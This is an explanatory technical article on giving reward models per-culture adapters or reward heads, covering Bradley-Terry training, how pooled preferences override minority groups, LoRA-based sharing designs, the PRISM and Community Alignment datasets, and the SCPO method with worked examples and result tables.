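# Culture-specific adapters and reward heads on a shared reward model

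## What is a per-culture adapter or reward head, and why add one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the answer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots. A language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Normally, one reward model represents everyone's preferences. A per-culture adapter or reward head is a small set of extra weights that changes the score for one group of people, in practice usually the raters from one country, while all groups share the rest of the network.

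Few published systems fit that description exactly. Most give the extra weights to individual users, and others attach adapters to the models that write answers, not to the models that score them. In their review of the field, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026, *CRISP*) name two recent efforts at culture-aware reward models. Only one has a separate part for each culture. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) train one reward model per country. Results about users may carry over to cultures, but that needs to be demonstrated. Oh and colleagues argue that a good fit to individuals does not establish balanced treatment of whole populations.

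### How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

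The reward model usually starts life as a language model too. Its backbone, the large pretrained network, turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers. An ordinary language model would use that list to predict the next word. A reward model instead has a reward head, a single linear layer that turns the list into a score. Write $e(x,y)$ for the backbone's representation of prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and $w$ for the weights of the head:

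$$r(x,y) = w \cdot e(x,y)$$

Raters never supply the score itself. They compare answers to the same prompt and pick one. The Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952, connects those choices to scores. It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ equal to the logistic function of the difference in scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

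A reward gap of 0 between two answers means an even split, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, and a gap of 2.2 means 90%. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, averaged over all pairs. If the model scores the chosen answer 2.2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss on that pair is about 0.1. If it scores the chosen answer 2.2 points lower, the loss is about 2.3, and the pair generally changes the weights more.

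The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A score of 3 means nothing on its own, and a 3 from one group's head need not mean the same thing as a 3 from another's. This is why *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports score differences for each of its configurations.

Once the reward model is ready, the language model trains against it. The usual objective, which *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out, is to maximize the expected reward minus $\alpha$ times the KL divergence, a penalty for drifting away from the original model's answers. Best-of-N selection uses the reward model without further training. The language model writes N answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

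### What pooling does to a smaller group

Developers typically pool the preferences of diverse users and train one reward model for everyone, as *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes. This works well where people agree, because each person's labels help predict everyone else's, but it fails where groups want opposite things.

Suppose a prompt has a formal answer and a casual one. Group A supplies 80% of the labels and prefers the formal answer 90% of the time. Group B supplies the other 20% and prefers the formal answer 10% of the time. The pooled share of votes for the formal answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

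For a single pair, let $p$ be the share of votes for the formal answer and $d$ its score minus the other answer's. The average loss is $-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(d))$. Its slope in $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability $\sigma(d)$ equals the vote share $p$, which happens at $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Labels used | Share of all labels | Prefer the formal answer | Best-fitting score gap | Accuracy of the pooled ranking |
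|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 90% | +2.2 | 90% |
| Group B | 20% | 10% | −2.2 | 10% |
| Pooled | 100% | 74% | +1.05 | 74% |

The pooled model scores the formal answer higher for everybody, which contradicts group B's preference. Its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that it ranks as the rater did, is 74% overall but only 10% for group B. More labels in the same proportions would not help, because the model has already fitted the average perfectly. Counting both groups equally does not help much either. The pooled share becomes 50% and the gap becomes zero, so the model scores the two answers equally even though both groups have a strong preference.

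Training against the score then makes the problem worse. With a KL penalty in the objective, the ideal language model multiplies its original odds of giving the formal answer by $e^{d/\alpha}$. With $d = 1.05$ and a penalty weight of $\alpha = 0.1$, the factor is about 35,000. A 74% majority among raters becomes a formal answer almost every time, even for members of group B, who chose the other answer nine times in ten. Best-of-N selection has the same tendency because it keeps the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead.

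Separate scores would fix this pair completely, with +2.2 for group A, −2.2 for group B, and 90% accuracy in both. But with completely separate models, neither model could learn from the other group's labels, even where the groups agree, and group B has only a quarter as many labels as group A. This is why researchers are interested in designs that share most of the network.

### Where a group's own part can sit

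One place is inside the backbone. The usual tool is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed as a cheap substitute for retraining a whole model. A neural network consists largely of weight matrices that multiply whatever comes in. LoRA freezes a matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

Here $x$ is the input to that layer (no longer the prompt) and $h$ is its output. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers and $B$ expands them to the size of the output, so the rank limits how much the correction can express. $B$ starts at zero, so at the first step of training the adapted network behaves exactly like the original.

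To score responses for different cultures, a developer would keep one $W_0$, train a pair $B_g, A_g$ for each group $g$, and load the pair for the group whose score is needed. The pairs are small. Hu and colleagues estimate that 100 adapted versions of the language model GPT-3 take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies. They also found that a rank of one or two could suffice on GPT-3, but they tested this on tasks such as summarising conversations and writing database queries. A country's preferences may need a higher rank.

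The group's part can also sit at the very end, as a reward head of its own:

$$r_g(x,y) = w_g \cdot e(x,y)$$

In the earlier example, suppose that one of the numbers in $e$ tracks formality and that the two answers differ by 1 on it. Group A's head gives that number a weight of +2.2 and group B's head gives it −2.2, so both groups get the right ranking from the same backbone. But a head cannot recover a distinction that the backbone has lost. If group B finds one answer respectful and another rude, and the backbone represents the two almost identically, no modest choice of $w_B$ will separate them. An adapter might, because it changes $e$ itself, but it has more weights to fit from the same few labels.

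A reward model can use both an adapter and a separate head. In *LoRe*, Bose and colleagues list several ways to build personal scores for individual users: a new linear layer over a frozen backbone, a small neural network in the same position, or a new final layer combined with LoRA adapters in earlier layers. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* combines an adapter with a head in an ordinary reward model with no groups.

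The remaining option is to train a whole expert model for each group. Oh and colleagues fine-tune a general reward model separately on comparisons from each of seven countries. The seven models start out the same but share no further training. Other countries' labels therefore can't outweigh Chile's in the Chilean model, but that model also learns nothing from the Mexican labels.

All three designs need someone to define the groups first. Bose and colleagues object to this, arguing that categories such as demographics are coarse and that many people's preferences do not match the category the designer put them in. A separate head for group B is no more help with the one in ten of its choices that favoured the formal answer than pooling was with the other nine.

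### Naming the culture in the prompt

A developer could leave the architecture unchanged and put the culture in the input, as Yuan and colleagues do. Their reward model covers 19 cultures with one backbone and one head, and it takes the culture as text, along with a social scenario, a question and an answer. They tested it by best-of-N selection. When their 4-billion-parameter model chose among 16 answers on CultureForest, a benchmark of open-ended social situations, the score was 60.2, compared with 56.9 for a random choice. All seven general reward models in the comparison did worse than random, including one with 70 billion parameters.

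*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also uses a single model with no per-culture weights. The model writes out cultural criteria before it judges, and its training rewards both suitable criteria and a correct verdict. It improved on its base model by more than 10% on average.

The pooled model in the example failed because its input was identical for both groups. A network that receives the group's name can in principle return +2.2 for one group and −2.2 for the other with the same weights, so the example is not an argument against such systems. In principle, the network can also score responses for a country that has no raters, if the backbone has learned something accurate about that country.

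The case for separate parts has to be narrower. In a model that relies on the prompt, every label changes weights that all cultures use, so a large group's data can still shift a small group's scores. By contrast, only one group's labels train each adapter or head. The source of the cultural information also matters. Oh and colleagues criticize earlier work on cultural prompting for relying on crafted prompts without real preference data. Yuan and colleagues did train on preference pairs, but the preferences came from a language model that graded answers against a written norm, rather than from members of the 19 cultures. On a sample of answers, the grader agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Yuan and colleagues compared their model only with general reward models, so the experiment does not show whether per-culture parts would have done better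 still.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

To train an adapter or reward head for one group, a developer has to know who gave each label. Many preference datasets do not record this. Two public ones do, and most results on group and personal reward models are based on them.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) came first. It covers 1,500 people recruited through the crowdworking site Prolific in late 2023. Participants filled in a survey on their background and values, then held conversations with 21 language models, some on any topic and some on values or controversial subjects. In the opening turn they rated up to four answers on a slider, and the system stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, each linked to a profile giving the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, religion, country of birth and country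 of residence.

The participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38, and almost half of them lived in the United States (386) or the United Kingdom (340). Seven other countries had between 54 and 86 residents each: South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Chile, Israel and Canada. Oh and colleagues use these seven. Every remaining country had fewer than 20, and none of the participants lived in India, China or Nigeria. About 99% of the text is in English.

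Kirk and colleagues found that the popularity of the 21 models varied with where people came from. One model gained seven places among participants from Africa, and another lost seven among those from Asia. A per-culture adapter or head should capture such differences, but they also found that rankings from samples of 100 people are noisy, and only 60 participants were born in Asia. People within the same country also disagreed. Among US participants, even the best-placed model had only a 45% chance of being a person's top choice in the opening turn.

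Community Alignment covers fewer countries but has far more labels. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 66% of them in languages other than English. Annotators chose the best of four answers and explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same answers. The paper also reports a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, and later work sometimes mistakenly gives that number as the size of the dataset.

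Zhang and colleagues prompted a single model to write several answers that represent diverse values, because language models otherwise tend to produce answers with similar values. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four contained no answer that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards security and survival. If a religious reader has to choose between four secular answers, no adapter can learn from that choice what the reader wanted. In their tests, fine-tuning on PRISM's original answers barely moved a model towards a chosen set of values, with win rates near chance, while fine-tuning on the deliberately varied answers raised win rates to around 70–90%. These tests steered models that write answers and used a language model as the judge, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models for countries. But both kinds of model learn from pairs, and a pair can only show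 a preference between the answers it contains.

Neither dataset has many labels per person. Zhang and colleagues give the median as 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. The number of usable pairs depends on how the data are prepared, since one choice among four answers yields three pairs. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested on a median of 15 PRISM pairs per person. For Community Alignment, they kept English-language data from people with at least 50 usable pairs, and their sample of 200 people had a median of 225 pairs each.

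Grouping people by country provides more comparisons than one person does, but the number varies widely. At 19 comparisons per person, the 65 residents of Chile in PRISM would supply roughly 1,200, and the 15 residents of Denmark would supply fewer than 300. Community Alignment covers five countries and averages about 47,000 comparisons for each.

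## How much should cultures share, and what does sharing save?

Any weights a country doesn't share must be learned from that country's labels alone. Sharing more weights leaves fewer to learn this way, but it also lets other countries' labels change that country's scores.

### From full copies to a few shared heads

The table gives the number of trained weights under five designs for twenty groups and a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a common size in models with about 8 billion parameters. The adapters have rank 8, and the heads take a representation of 4,096 numbers as input.

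| Design | What the groups share | Calculation | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full copy for each group | The starting point only | 20 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 335.5 million |
| Separate LoRA adapters | The frozen matrix | 20 × 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) | 1.31 million |
| Adapters with a common $B$ | The frozen matrix and $B$ | 8 × 4,096 + 20 × 8 × 4,096 | 688,128 |
| One linear head per group | The whole backbone | 20 × 4,096 | 81,920 |
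| Eight shared heads, weighted by group | The backbone and the heads | 8 × 4,096 + 20 × 8 | 32,928 |

The largest saving, a factor of 256, comes from replacing full copies with separate adapters, which share no trainable weights. Giving the adapters a common $B$ then removes a little under half of the remaining weights. Heads save even more relative to adapters in practice than in the table, because a model uses heads only at the end, while developers usually adapt many matrices. With 64 matrices, separate adapters have 84 million weights and adapters with a common $B$ have 44 million, but the twenty heads still have 81,920.

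Storage is nonetheless a weak reason to share. At two bytes each, 84 million weights take up about 170 megabytes, next to 16 gigabytes for a backbone with 8 billion parameters. Labels are much harder to get. In the single matrix of the example, Chile's roughly 1,200 comparisons in PRISM would have to determine 65,536 weights if Chile had its own adapter, or 32,768 if all countries used the same $B$. A separate head has 4,096 weights. With eight shared heads, the kind of design that Bose and colleagues use in *LoRe*, Chile has only eight weights of its own. A network can learn from fewer labels than it has weights because it starts from a pretrained backbone, but only Chile's labels can help set the weights that belong to Chile alone.

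### P-ShareLoRA: one common B matrix

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, analysed and tested adapters with a common $B$. They modelled individual raters, not cultures. Their method, P-ShareLoRA, starts from a pretrained reward model with weights $\Theta^{\text{init}}$ and gives rater $i$ the weights

$$\Theta_i = \Theta^{\text{init}} + B W_i$$

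$B$ has $d_1$ rows and $k$ columns and is the same for everyone. $W_i$ has $k$ rows and $d_2$ columns, belongs to rater $i$, and takes the place of LoRA's $A$. The rank is $k$. Training fits all of these matrices together by maximising the probability of every rater's choices:

$$\max_{B,\,W_1,\dots,W_N} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N_p} \log \sigma\big(r_i(x_{ij},y^+_{ij}) - r_i(x_{ij},y^-_{ij})\big)$$

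There are $N$ raters with $N_p$ comparisons each. Every comparison changes $B$, but only rater $i$'s comparisons change $W_i$. Finally, the method trains a language model for each rater. It guards against errors in the estimated reward by using the least favourable reward function within a margin of the estimate.

Raters who share $B$ can still disagree. They share the directions in which the layer's output can change, but each rater's $W_i$ determines how far the output moves in each direction and for which inputs. One rater's $W_i$ can use a column of $B$ with a positive sign and another's with a negative sign, which is enough to reverse a ranking, as with separate heads.

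Liu and colleagues measure the complexity of each design by its bracketing number, which counts how many small sets it takes to cover all the reward functions that the design can express. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, their upper bounds on the logarithm of that number are:

| Design | Complexity term |
|---|---|
| Full tuning | $N d_1 d_2$ |
| Separate LoRA adapters | $N k (d_1 + d_2)$ |
| LoRA adapters with a common $B$ | $k (d_1 + N d_2)$ |

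These terms generalize the parameter counts in the earlier example. If $d_1 = d_2$, the last term divided by the one above it is $(N+1)/2N$, which is 75% for two groups and 52.5% for twenty. A common $B$ on a square matrix therefore saves at most about half of the adapter's parameters, however many groups share it. It saves more where the output is wider than the input, up to 80% if $d_1 = 4d_2$.

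The number of labels that each rater must supply follows the same pattern. Let $\epsilon$ be the average reward that raters may lose because the model has learned their preferences imperfectly, and $\delta$ the probability that the guarantee fails. For full tuning, $N_p$ has to grow as $\frac{d_1 d_2}{\epsilon}\log\frac{N}{\delta}$. With a common $B$ it grows as

$$\frac{k d_1/N + k d_2}{\epsilon}\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

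The square root in the bound below would suggest $\epsilon^2$ instead of $\epsilon$, but that does not affect the comparison. In the example, $d_1 d_2$ is 16.8 million and $k d_1/N + k d_2$ is about 34,400. The theory leaves the constants open, so neither figure is a number of labels, but the second expression still shows the effect of adding groups. As $N$ grows, more groups share the work of learning $B$, so $k d_1/N$ shrinks towards zero, but $k d_2$ stays at 32,768. Adding twenty more countries would therefore do almost nothing to reduce the number of Chilean labels needed to learn Chile's own $W_i$.

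The bound for a single rater also shows what happens when people's preferences do not fit the common structure. It limits how much expected reward rater $i$ loses compared with a target language model, such as the best one for that rater:

$$\text{loss}_i \le c\,\sqrt{\frac{C}{N N_p\,\nu} + \frac{k d_2 + \log(N/\delta)}{N_p} + \frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_{\text{tail}}}{N}} + b_i}$$

Here $C$ is the complexity of the common-$B$ design, including its logarithmic factor, and $c$ is a constant. $\nu$ is large when the raters' ideal updates lie mainly along $k$ common directions. $\Sigma_{\text{tail}}$ is the total part of those updates that the best $k$ directions miss, and $b_i$ is rater $i$'s part of that total. Neither term shrinks as labels accumulate, so both act as a permanent bias. They vanish only if some $B$ of rank $k$ fits every rater exactly.

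The bias can fall entirely on one group. Suppose the rank is 1 and nineteen groups each need an update of size 1 along the same output direction, while the twentieth needs an update of size 2 at right angles to it. The best common $B$ fits the nineteen, because their squared sizes add up to 19, compared with 4 for the twentieth. The misfit averages only 0.2 per group, but all of it falls on the twentieth, whose adapter then does nothing. Rank 2 would fit all twenty groups. This example, like the theorem, assumes that every group has the same number of labels. PRISM's label counts are uneven, so a country with few labels would have even less influence on $B$.

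Liu and colleagues tested the method on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, using 5,373 training comparisons from each of the five raters with the most comparisons. The baselines included one adapter shared by all five raters, a separate adapter for each, and an older design that freezes the first 70% of the layers and gives each rater a personal copy of the rest. With rank-32 adapters, P-ShareLoRA was 74.65% accurate on Llama-3 8B, compared with 73.25% for the previous state of the art. On GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%.

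Those leads are small, about 87 and 50 of the 6,190 validation comparisons, and each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.6 percentage points. The best schedule trained one adapter for everybody before the raters got their own parts, but this shared stage lasted two of the three passes through the data on GPT-J and only 0.3 of a pass on Llama-3. The experiment's "groups" are five individuals, each of whom supplied more than four times as many comparisons as all the Chilean residents in PRISM together, so it doesn't test cultures or groups with few labels.

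### Which half of the adapter to share

Earlier designs such as HydraLoRA share $A$ instead, because the $A$ matrices of adapters for different tasks are very similar. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, traced the similarity mostly to identical starting values. $A$ matrices that started from different random values had little in common, even for the same task. $A$ also barely changed during training, while $B$ changed a great deal. Ban and Ji then gave each of eight parties a different language task and let them share either $A$ or $B$. Sharing $B$ gave an average score of 66.3 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 44.3 for sharing $A$. Liu and colleagues found that sharing $B$ was also more accurate than sharing $A$ in reward models, for all five raters and on both backbones.

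*Rethinking Factor Sharing in Federated LoRA* (2026) derives the error from sharing $A$ and from sharing $B$, and concludes that the better choice can depend on the rank. Sharing $A$ makes every group's adapter use the same input features, while sharing $B$ makes every adapter change the output in the same directions. If people in two countries respond to the same features of an answer but value them differently, sharing $A$ might do little harm. No experiment has compared the two choices on reward models for countries.

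### Interference and transfer

Transfer occurs when one group's labels improve the scores for another group. Interference occurs when different groups' labels pull shared weights in different directions during training, making the scores worse for at least one group. Both can happen in the same model, but an experiment usually measures only their net effect, by comparing a group's accuracy after joint training with its accuracy after training on only its own labels.

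The formal and casual answers from the previous section illustrate interference. Training starts with a score gap of zero, so the model predicts a 50% chance for each answer. Group A prefers the formal answer 90% of the time, so its average label pushes the gap up by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Group B's average label pushes it down by 0.4. Since group A supplies 80% of the labels, the net push is 0.32 − 0.08 = 0.24 towards the formal answer, and group B's scores get worse from the first step. When both groups prefer the accurate answer in a pair 90% of the time, both groups' average labels push the same way, and group B benefits from four of group A's labels for each of its own.

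*Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* (2026) turns this into a test. A gradient is the list of slopes that tells training how to change each weight. Two tasks conflict if the cosine between their gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ is negative:

$$\cos(g_i,g_j)=\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert}<0$$

The paper argues that low-rank adapters make such conflicts more frequent and more severe, because they leave fewer directions in which to change the model.

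However, opposite preferences don't necessarily conflict in a shared $B$. The gradient for $B$ is the loss gradient at the layer's output multiplied by $W_i x$. If two groups have opposite preferences and their $W_i$ have opposite signs, both factors change sign between the groups and the product stays the same, so both groups update $B$ in the same direction. Conflict arises when groups need different directions and the rank is too low to represent them all.

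The cosine test can miss that second problem. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared examples that annotators agreed on with ones they disputed, in a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A rank-4 adapter became worse on the disputed examples even though the gradients from the two sets pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.82 at the end of training. Full tuning learned both kinds, although its cosine fell to about 0.25. The paper's explanation is that the adapter lacked capacity. If the same holds for reward models, a developer who finds that accuracy is falling for one country should try a higher rank before giving up on sharing.

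### Measurements in reward models with several groups

The clearest measurement of interference comes from *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026). In one of its two datasets, each user has one of five preference types. Two majority types together cover 85% of users, and three minority types cover 5% each. The researchers built this imbalance into the data, so the minorities are not cultures.

| Reward model | Accuracy for minority types | Accuracy for majority types |
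|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no user information | 31.47% | 78.76% |
| Shared, with user identity and past choices | 69.67% | 78.40% |
| The same model, then trained further on minority labels | 82.73% | 49.41% |
| *PAFO*'s single combined model | 74.47% | 78.72% |

The pooled model did worse than chance for the minorities, as it did for group B in the example. Further training on minority labels added 13 points for the minorities but left the majority at chance. *PAFO* trains specialists for the different groups, then trains one model to reproduce each specialist's score gaps on comparisons from that specialist's group. This protects the majority but loses about eight of the 13 points the minorities gained.

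Zhao and colleagues want a single model because a user's group is often unknown in deployment. A developer who knows the user's country could use the specialist for the minority, with 82.73% accuracy, and the shared model for everyone else, with 78.40%. The specialist started from the shared model, so part of its accuracy may come from transfer. Two other personalised methods in the comparison scored only 31% and 34% for the minorities, so giving a shared network information about the user does not ensure that it learns to use that information.

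Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, measured transfer more directly. They compared separate reward heads for a majority and a minority with a design that puts a shared trainable layer before the two heads. In a film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were positive and, to a lesser degree, short. In a maths task, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted long, step-by-step explanations. Formulas generated all the labels. The researchers trained a language model with each design and scored its answers by the minority's true formula:

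| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate heads | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, separate heads | Maths, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped the minority at every size in the review task, where the groups shared a preference and did not directly disagree. In the maths task, it helped when the minority made up 10% of the data or less and hurt at 15% or more. A plausible reason is that the groups disagree about length, and a tiny minority gains more from the majority's labels than it loses to the disagreement, while a larger one no longer needs those labels. But these results are noisy. Separate heads did better with 1% of the data than with 5% or 10%, which is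 hard to explain by the amount of data.

Mukherjee and colleagues also prove a bound in which every group's error shrinks with the total number of labels from all groups. This bound is too optimistic for the smallest groups. If a group supplied no labels, nothing would determine how it weights the shared features, however much data the other groups provided. Liu and colleagues' bound avoids this problem because it keeps a term that depends only on the rater's own labels.

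Interference probably grows with the variety of raters. *PrefMoE* (2026) tested reward models for simulated control tasks rather than language, and raised the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. With 10 annotators, a single shared encoder did about as well as a set of experts. With 100, it did much worse than the experts, whose performance had hardly changed.

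Transfer also depends on whose labels the model learns from. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models on 800,000 pairs from each of several online forums and tested each model on the other sources. The model trained on StackExchange data transferred best and outperformed those trained on Reddit and Quora data on every general preference benchmark. A large group is therefore not necessarily a good source of labels for a small one. Comparable measurements are missing for countries, since Oh and colleagues tuned their models separately and so cannot show transfer between countries.

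### Shared adapters for cultures in models that answer questions

Researchers have compared shared and separate cultural adapters in models that write or choose answers. In *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026), one adapter for Chinese, Indonesian and Sri Lankan data reached an average accuracy of 0.796, compared with 0.770 for three separate adapters. Accuracy rose most on the Sri Lankan data, from 0.834 to 0.890, and fell slightly on the Chinese data, from 0.788 to 0.785. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that a small set of examples from one Arab country improved results for the others by 2–5% on average.

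*CoCoA* (2026) also found a drawback to sharing. A joint adapter for ten cultural settings reduced one bias score from 36.4 to 17.2, about 91% of the improvement from ten separate adapters. On a second score, where 50 means balance, the joint adapter scored 56.2 and the separate ones 50.3. Separate adapters that all used the joint adapter's training settings scored 53.5, so much of the gap came from using the same settings everywhere, and only the remaining 2.7 points look like interference. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that adding more cultures to the training data does not always improve results.

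These findings do not show which countries should share an adapter. *MET* (2026) trained a model on moral reasoning in one language at a time, tested it in six, and found that transfer depended on how similar the languages were, not the cultures. Training on either Korean or Hindi, which both put the verb last, raised the score in the other by 2.1 points. Grouping countries by culture, the obvious choice, may therefore not be the best one. PRISM is almost entirely in English, so transfer between its countries would have to come from something other than similar grammar.

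## Does an adapter trained on one country's data represent that country?

An adapter for Chile should pass two tests. It should predict the choices of Chileans outside its training data better than a general reward model does, and better than an adapter trained on, say, Canadian labels. The second test matters because extra training on similar conversations can raise accuracy whichever country the raters come from. Oh and colleagues ran only the first test, on reward models. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, ran the second on language models, and most of their adapters failed it.

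### How SCPO selects and weights a country's labels

In Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), Oh and colleagues start every country's model from the same general reward model, which they call the global model. They also use its scores as a reference for what people in general prefer. They tried two global models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. They tuned Tülu 3 with LoRA, so its country versions are similar to the per-culture adapters described earlier.

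The method first filters the country's labels. It keeps a pair only if the global model gives the rater's choice, $y^+$, a low enough probability:

$$p_{\text{glo}} = \sigma\big(r_{\text{glo}}(x,y^+) - r_{\text{glo}}(x,y^-)\big) < \tau$$

The default threshold $\tau = 0.5$ keeps only the pairs on which the global model disagrees with the rater, about 41% of the data for the OpenAssistant model. The global model is meant to cover the preferences the country shares with everyone else. Filtering reduces computing time but not annotation, because a rater must label each pair before the filter can discard it.

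The second step gives each remaining pair a weight:

$$W = \min\Big(e^{(r_{\text{glo}}(x,y^+) - r_{\text{glo}}(x,y^-))/\beta},\; 1\Big)$$

The weight is 1 if the global model agrees with the rater and falls towards zero as the disagreement grows. A smaller $\beta$ makes it fall faster, and the default is 1. Training then minimises the usual loss, with each pair multiplied by its weight:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[W \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

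Here $r$ is the country's model, and $r_{\text{glo}}$ stays fixed. Oh and colleagues argue that a mild disagreement is probably a real cultural difference, while an extreme one is more likely to be an error or a view the model should not learn.

One of their examples comes from a South African rater who asked how many countries use the death penalty. The rater gave 85 points to an answer that named a figure and 30 to one that said it was hard to give a precise number. The global model scored them −0.06 and 1.02, a gap of −1.08 (preferred minus rejected). So $p_{\text{glo}}$ is 0.25 and the pair passes the filter. Its weight is $e^{-1.08} = 0.34$, which cuts its loss at the start of training from 1.37 to 0.47.

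The weights shift the most influence from the pairs on which the rater and the global model disagree most to those on which the global model has no clear preference. At the start of training, an unweighted pair pushes the score gap towards the rater's choice with strength $1 - p_{\text{glo}}$, which is greatest for the largest disagreements. With $\beta = 1$, a disagreeing pair has weight $p_{\text{glo}}/(1-p_{\text{glo}})$, which reduces its push to $p_{\text{glo}}$, so larger disagreements now have less influence. In the South African example, the push falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

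### Disagreement with the global model is not always cultural

Another pair that can pass the filter came from a Canadian who asked whether they were too old to learn Japanese. One answer addressed the question, and the other continued in the voice of a 58-year-old who had always wanted to learn a language. The rater disliked both but gave the first 31 points and the second 11. The global model scored the second 6.25 reward points higher. The disagreement arose because the global model scored a bad answer highly, and nothing about the rater's choice is distinctively Canadian. The weight of 0.002 then nearly removes the pair, although the rater was right.

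Which preferences count as distinctive also depends on the reference model. The OpenAssistant model disagrees with Chilean raters on 45% of the test pairs, and Tülu 3 disagrees with them on 36%. The Chilean preferences are the same in both comparisons, so part of the difference is probably error in the weaker model. Oh and colleagues caution that these disagreements are a convenient definition of distinctive preferences and do not capture authentic cultural values.

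Another problem with filtering is that it selects pairs by the label itself. Suppose that 90% of a country's raters prefer the accurate answer in some pair, and the global model already predicts 90%, so nothing needs to change. The table shows how strongly the average label pushes the score gap under each method, where plus means towards the accurate answer.

| Training on the country's pairs | Push from the 90% | Push from the 10% | Total |
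|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tuning | +0.09 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Weighting only | +0.09 | −0.01 | +0.08 |
| Filtering only | 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Filtering and weighting | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Only plain tuning leaves the model unchanged. Weighting alone exaggerates the global view. Filtering alone discards every label from the 90%, so the model learns only from the 10%, and the country appears to prefer inaccurate answers. Combining weighting and filtering nearly cancels the two errors. These errors can arise without any cultural difference if raters sometimes disagree with their compatriots.

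### Accuracy in seven countries

The results follow the same pattern. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven countries. The middle column covers only the test pairs on which the OpenAssistant model disagreed with the rater, so that model's accuracy there is zero by definition.

| Training on the country's pairs | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, disagreeing pairs | Tülu 3, all pairs |
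|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.55 | 0 | 62.55 |
| Plain tuning | 62.12 | 27.37 | 62.86 |
| Filtering only | 46.87 | 63.01 | 39.11 |
| Weighting only | 61.13 | 18.21 | 63.01 |
| Filtering and weighting, default | 62.72 | 40.57 | 61.36 |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.42 | 28.69 | 61.79 |

Filtering alone does worse than chance on both models. Reversing every Tülu 3 ranking would give 37.45% accuracy, and the filtered version reached 39.11%, so it had mostly learned to contradict the global model. On the disagreeing pairs, the four default methods rank as the example predicts, with weighting lowest, then plain tuning, then weighting and filtering combined, then filtering alone. High accuracy on those pairs is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a culture.

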